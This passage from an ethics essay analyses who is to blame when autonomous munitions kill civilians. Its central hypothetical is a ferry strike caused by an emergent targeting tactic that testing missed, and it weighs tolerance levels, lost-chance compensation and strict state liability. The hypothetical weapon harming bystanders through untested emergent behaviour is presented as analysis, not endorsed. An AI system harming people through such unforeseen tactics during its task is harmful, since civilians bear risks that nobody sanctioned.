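Philosophers call this tracing. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it hits a pedestrian, but we trace the death back to the choice to drink and drive, and we blame the driver because that choice was wrong. If a sober, healthy driver has a first seizure at the wheel and kills someone, we can also trace the death to the decision to drive, but nobody blames the driver. So after tracing a death to an earlier decision, we still have to show that the decision was faulty.

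Calderonio faces this difficulty in a second version of the factory, where the robots find a part missing and improvise a replacement. Holding the person at the button fully responsible for any resulting harm "may be too much", because that person could neither foresee nor control the change. Similarly, the claim about negligent institutions is convincing for a ministry that chose not to test, but the ministry in the ferry case made no obviously negligent choice.

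Part of the disagreement is about the word "responsible". It can mean that someone deserves blame, or only that someone must explain what happened and pay compensation. A state should do the latter whenever its weapons kill bystanders, but blame is warranted only if someone was at fault.

### The detection dilemma

If the alleged fault is a missing test, blame runs into a problem that we can set out in steps:

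1. A person is to blame for the deaths only if that person's fault helped to cause them.
2. The only fault that anyone alleges is leaving out a test.
3. If feasible testing would have revealed the tactic, leaving it out was a fault that caused the deaths.
4. If no feasible testing would have revealed the tactic, leaving it out made no difference to the deaths.
5. Therefore, if no feasible testing would have revealed the tactic, nobody is to blame for the deaths.

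The conclusion is awkward because it protects the makers of the weapons that are hardest to test. A developer could even avoid some blame by choosing a more opaque design.

Detection was feasible, on the fairer reading of the word, if a reasonable search by people who did not know the answer would probably have found the tactic. Once investigators know about the ferry, an engineer can switch off the simulated engines and reproduce the strike in an afternoon. But before the strike, the engineers did not know which of thousands of such changes to try. If being able to reproduce a strike afterwards were enough, almost every tactic would count as detectable and somebody would be to blame for almost every death. Hindsight makes it hard to judge what a reasonable search would have found, which is another reason to keep dated records of what the search covered.

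### Faults other than a missing test

Premise 2 is the easiest to reject, because a ministry chooses not only which tests to run but also whether to field a weapon that it knows it cannot test. A doctor who gives patients a drug that nobody has trialled cannot excuse a death by showing that a trial would have been too small to reveal the side effect, because the mistake was giving the drug. A ministry makes the same mistake if it fields a swarm that keeps changing its behaviour in flight, and the ICRC would describe using such a swarm as blind firing.

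This reply fits the ferry case less well. Engineers tested those munitions at length, and some doubt remains about any complicated system or any soldier. We need a way to decide how much doubt is acceptable.

The ministry could also have left the munitions in storage or fielded them with tighter limits. If its rules had barred dives within 300 metres of river crossings, fuel stations and markets, the passengers would have lived, even though nobody knew about the engines. The missing limit helped to cause the deaths even if no test would have prevented them. It does not matter that nobody foresaw the ferry, because under negligence law only the kind of harm generally has to be foreseeable.

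Whether omitting the limit was a fault depends on how much the limit would have reduced the munitions' effectiveness. If launchers spend most of their time in open country, the reduction is small and the omission is hard to defend. If they nearly always travel among civilians, the limit makes the munitions almost useless, and the surviving launchers go on killing people. A military can always decline to field a weapon, but doing so is not always right.

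Another reply is that skipping the tests is wrong whether or not they would have worked, because it takes a risk with other people's lives. Suppose two ministries field different munitions without testing them. A few simulated flights would have exposed the first munition's tactic, but no reasonable search would have found the second's. Both ministries were equally careless, so it would be odd to condemn one and clear the other. We can blame both for the risk they took, but only the first for deaths that testing would have prevented. The victims' families in the second case may find that unsatisfying, but it is enough for discipline, since a ministry can dismiss an official for skipping tests before anyone dies.

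### Paying for a lost chance

Courts have faced a similar causation problem in medicine. A claimant normally has to show that proper care would more likely than not have prevented the harm. In *Herskovits v. Group Health Cooperative* (1983), a late diagnosis of lung cancer had cut a patient's chance of surviving five years from 39% to 25%. The patient would probably have died anyway, but the Supreme Court of Washington State let the claim go ahead. The House of Lords rejected a comparable claim in *Gregg v Scott* (2005).

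Suppose a ministry skips a search that had a 30% chance of revealing a tactic, and a strike then causes a $20 million loss. Under the normal rule, the families receive nothing, so the ministry has no financial reason to search. If a court instead compensates them for the lost chance, they receive 30% of $20 million, or $6 million. Over ten such cases, the ministry pays $60 million, which equals the loss from the three strikes that searching would have prevented on average.

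This is a sensible way to put a price on skipped tests, but it does not help the families of the ferry passengers. The ministry ran every reasonable search, so the passengers did not lose a chance because of a skipped test.

### A tolerance for failure

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, offer a way to decide how much doubt is acceptable, starting with the example of a bridge that collapses. If a driver took an overweight lorry across, the driver is to blame. If the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame, and probably the inspector too. But nobody is to blame if the bridge fell in a flood expected once in 300 years and building for such a flood would have wasted money needed elsewhere. Simpson and Müller call the required degree of reliability the tolerance level, and setting it involves moral judgement as well as engineering.

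A public authority would set the tolerance level for autonomous weapons, and test and license each design. Engineers would have to meet that level, and commanders would have to stay within the conditions it assumes. Anyone who failed in these duties would be to blame for the resulting deaths. If everyone fulfilled them, the weapon might still occasionally kill civilians, and those deaths would be nobody's fault. Simpson and Müller do not regard this as a moral anomaly, because we accept it elsewhere. For example, a company may be justified in selling a malaria drug that makes a few patients hallucinate, even if it owes them compensation.

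The argument for excusing developers has two conditions. The weapon must expose the enemy's civilians to less risk than an all-human force would, and the risk must be as low as is technologically feasible. A developer that has not searched seriously for harmful tactics fails the second condition, so the argument applies only to developers that have.

Matthias would object, rightly, that a machine's average performance cannot settle who is responsible for a particular error, such as the one that killed the passengers. But a good average does help to show whether the decision to field the weapon was justified, and blame depends on that. Sparrow may be closer to this position than he seems. He accepts that some deaths in war are accidents nobody can justly answer for, and objects to weapons for which such deaths are typical. If thorough searching made deaths like those at the ferry rare, his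 principle would not clearly forbid the munitions.

### Who sets the tolerance, and who bears the risk

The state that fields a weapon will usually set its tolerance. Its soldiers gain most from a lax one, and the people at the ferry have no say. Simpson and Müller recognise this problem and want international organisations to hold badly run states to account. If a legal standard is laxer than morality requires, and the engineers could not reasonably have known, Simpson and Müller hold the public responsible. That is fair to the engineers, but it leaves states largely to judge themselves.

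An average can also hide a shift of risk from some civilians to others. Suppose 100,000 people live where the launchers operate, and 10,000 of them regularly use ferries.

| Group | Expected deaths with human crews | Expected deaths with the munitions |
|---|---|---|
| 90,000 people who avoid ferries | 9 | 1 |
| 10,000 ferry users | 1 | 5 |
| Everyone | 10 | 6 |

The munitions save four lives overall, but a ferry user's risk rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2,000. Simpson and Müller reject policies of this kind because they think precautions must aim to protect each person, not just reduce the total. They accept unequal benefits only where nobody ends up in more danger. Testers would therefore have to check the tolerance for each group separately. Separate checks matter especially for emergent tactics, which can concentrate strikes in particular places.

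It is also unclear how anyone can verify a tolerance for behaviour that nobody has described. Defining the tolerance by the harm helps, because testers can then check a limit of one strike near bystanders per 10,000 missions without knowing what tactic might cause it. By the 3/n rule, they need about 30,000 missions without such a strike. The munitions in the ferry case completed ten times that number, but their record was still misleading because no simulated bus had its engine off.

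Checking therefore has to continue in the field. Simpson and Müller point out that one patient's hallucination cannot show whether a drug is within its tolerance, since that depends on how many other patients had one. An early weapon failure is still a warning, because if the true rate were one bad strike in 10,000 missions, the chance of seeing any in the first 400 would be only about 4%. A ministry that sees one that early should ground the munitions and investigate.

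### Deaths without a culprit

If nobody is to blame, the families may still deserve compensation. In *War Torts*, Crootof (2016) considers weapons that do something resembling a war crime although nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. The law professor Geoffrey Corn proposes "procurement responsibility", which would hold the officials who acquire a weapon accountable for foreseeable failures in its review. Crootof objects that fatal mistakes are common in war, so if negligence were enough for a war crime, every commander would be a war criminal and the label would lose its force. Corn's proposal would cover officials who ignored traffic, but probably not those in the ferry case, where the failure was much harder to foresee.

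Crootof would instead make the state pay even if nobody was careless. Under this strict liability, the families would not have to prove what a test would have found, so the detection dilemma would not block their claim. The state would also have a reason to use such weapons less often and more carefully. There is some precedent for paying without admitting fault. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on the Iranian airliner that the *Vincennes* shot down.

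The proposal may not cover the ferry, because it applies to serious violations of the law of war. The strike probably did not break the rule of proportionality, because nobody expected passengers there. Crootof cites a broader proposal by Michael Reisman, under which states would compensate civilians for unintended injuries even if the attack was lawful. That would cover the ferry, but also many lawful artillery strikes, so states are less likely to accept it.

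Recent legal work generally finds it easier to hold states responsible than individuals. Magdalena Pacholska argues that military AI raises no unique issues under the law of state responsibility. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) agrees that a state can be held responsible for its decision to authorise a weapon, because it is responsible for the conduct of its own organs. Individual guilt is harder to establish, since a weapon acting at machine speed may give a commander no warning before the harm. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) also points out that contributing to an attack does not by itself make someone guilty.

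In July 2026, a Russian drone guided by experimental AI killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, reports that its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. The drone had no link to them in flight, failed to clear a building, and exploded near people who were sheltering. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that the operators chose a category of target rather than a specific victim, and wants enforceable duties for states and liability for the companies that build such weapons. The case shows that prosecution may be difficult, but it is weak evidence that nobody was to blame. Failing to clear a building looks more like a flight error than an emergent strategy, and the decision to send an experimental drone to blow up fuel tanks near civilians itself looks faulty.

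Another approach is to have someone accept responsibility in advance. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, call this a "blank check" from a person of sufficiently high standing. Taddeo and Blanchard propose a similar "moral gambit", which *A Moral Bind?* (2023) examines in the institutions where forces would probably use these weapons. Signing ensures that somebody has to answer to the families, though it does not make a blameless person guilty. It also gives the signatory a good reason to ask about untested situations beforehand. If the signature is voluntary, it reduces Sparrow's worry about unfairness. A junior officer under orders may have little choice, so the signatory should be senior enough to refuse.

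### Three versions of the case

We can now compare the ferry case with two versions of the original road-junction case.

| | No testing | Standard testing | Thorough search |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens before fielding | Nobody tests the munitions | Engineers fly several hundred missions without traffic | Engineers add traffic, retrain and search for harmful tactics |
| Where people die | Busy junction | Busy junction | Ferry queue |
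| Would a reasonable search have found the tactic? | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Who is to blame for the deaths? | Whoever fielded the munitions untested | Engineers, officials and the lawyer, in different shares | Nobody, if the remaining risk was justified |

Blame is easy to assign when testing was skipped. A few simulated flights with traffic would have exposed the danger, so omitting them was a fault that caused the deaths.

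Blame is harder to assign when the testing was standard, because everyone followed the procedure and had a clean record. But the engineers, the officials and the lawyer could each have exposed the tactic with one good question, so each still bears some blame. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) recommends accountability for the whole system of people and machines, since errors in war usually come from several linked mistakes. That approach helps identify what to repair, but it should not stop anyone from asking who left the traffic out of the tests. A junior engineer who followed the standard deserves less blame than the officials who set it.

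If a thorough search missed the strategy, nobody is to blame, provided the ministry had good reason to think the munitions safer for civilians than the alternatives and had imposed every limit it reasonably could. But once investigators understand the ferry strike, the ministry knows about the engines, and it will be to blame for the next deaths if it keeps flying the same software over ferries. It should also warn every other force that uses the software. The next developer who trains such a weapon will have no excuse for leaving every engine running.
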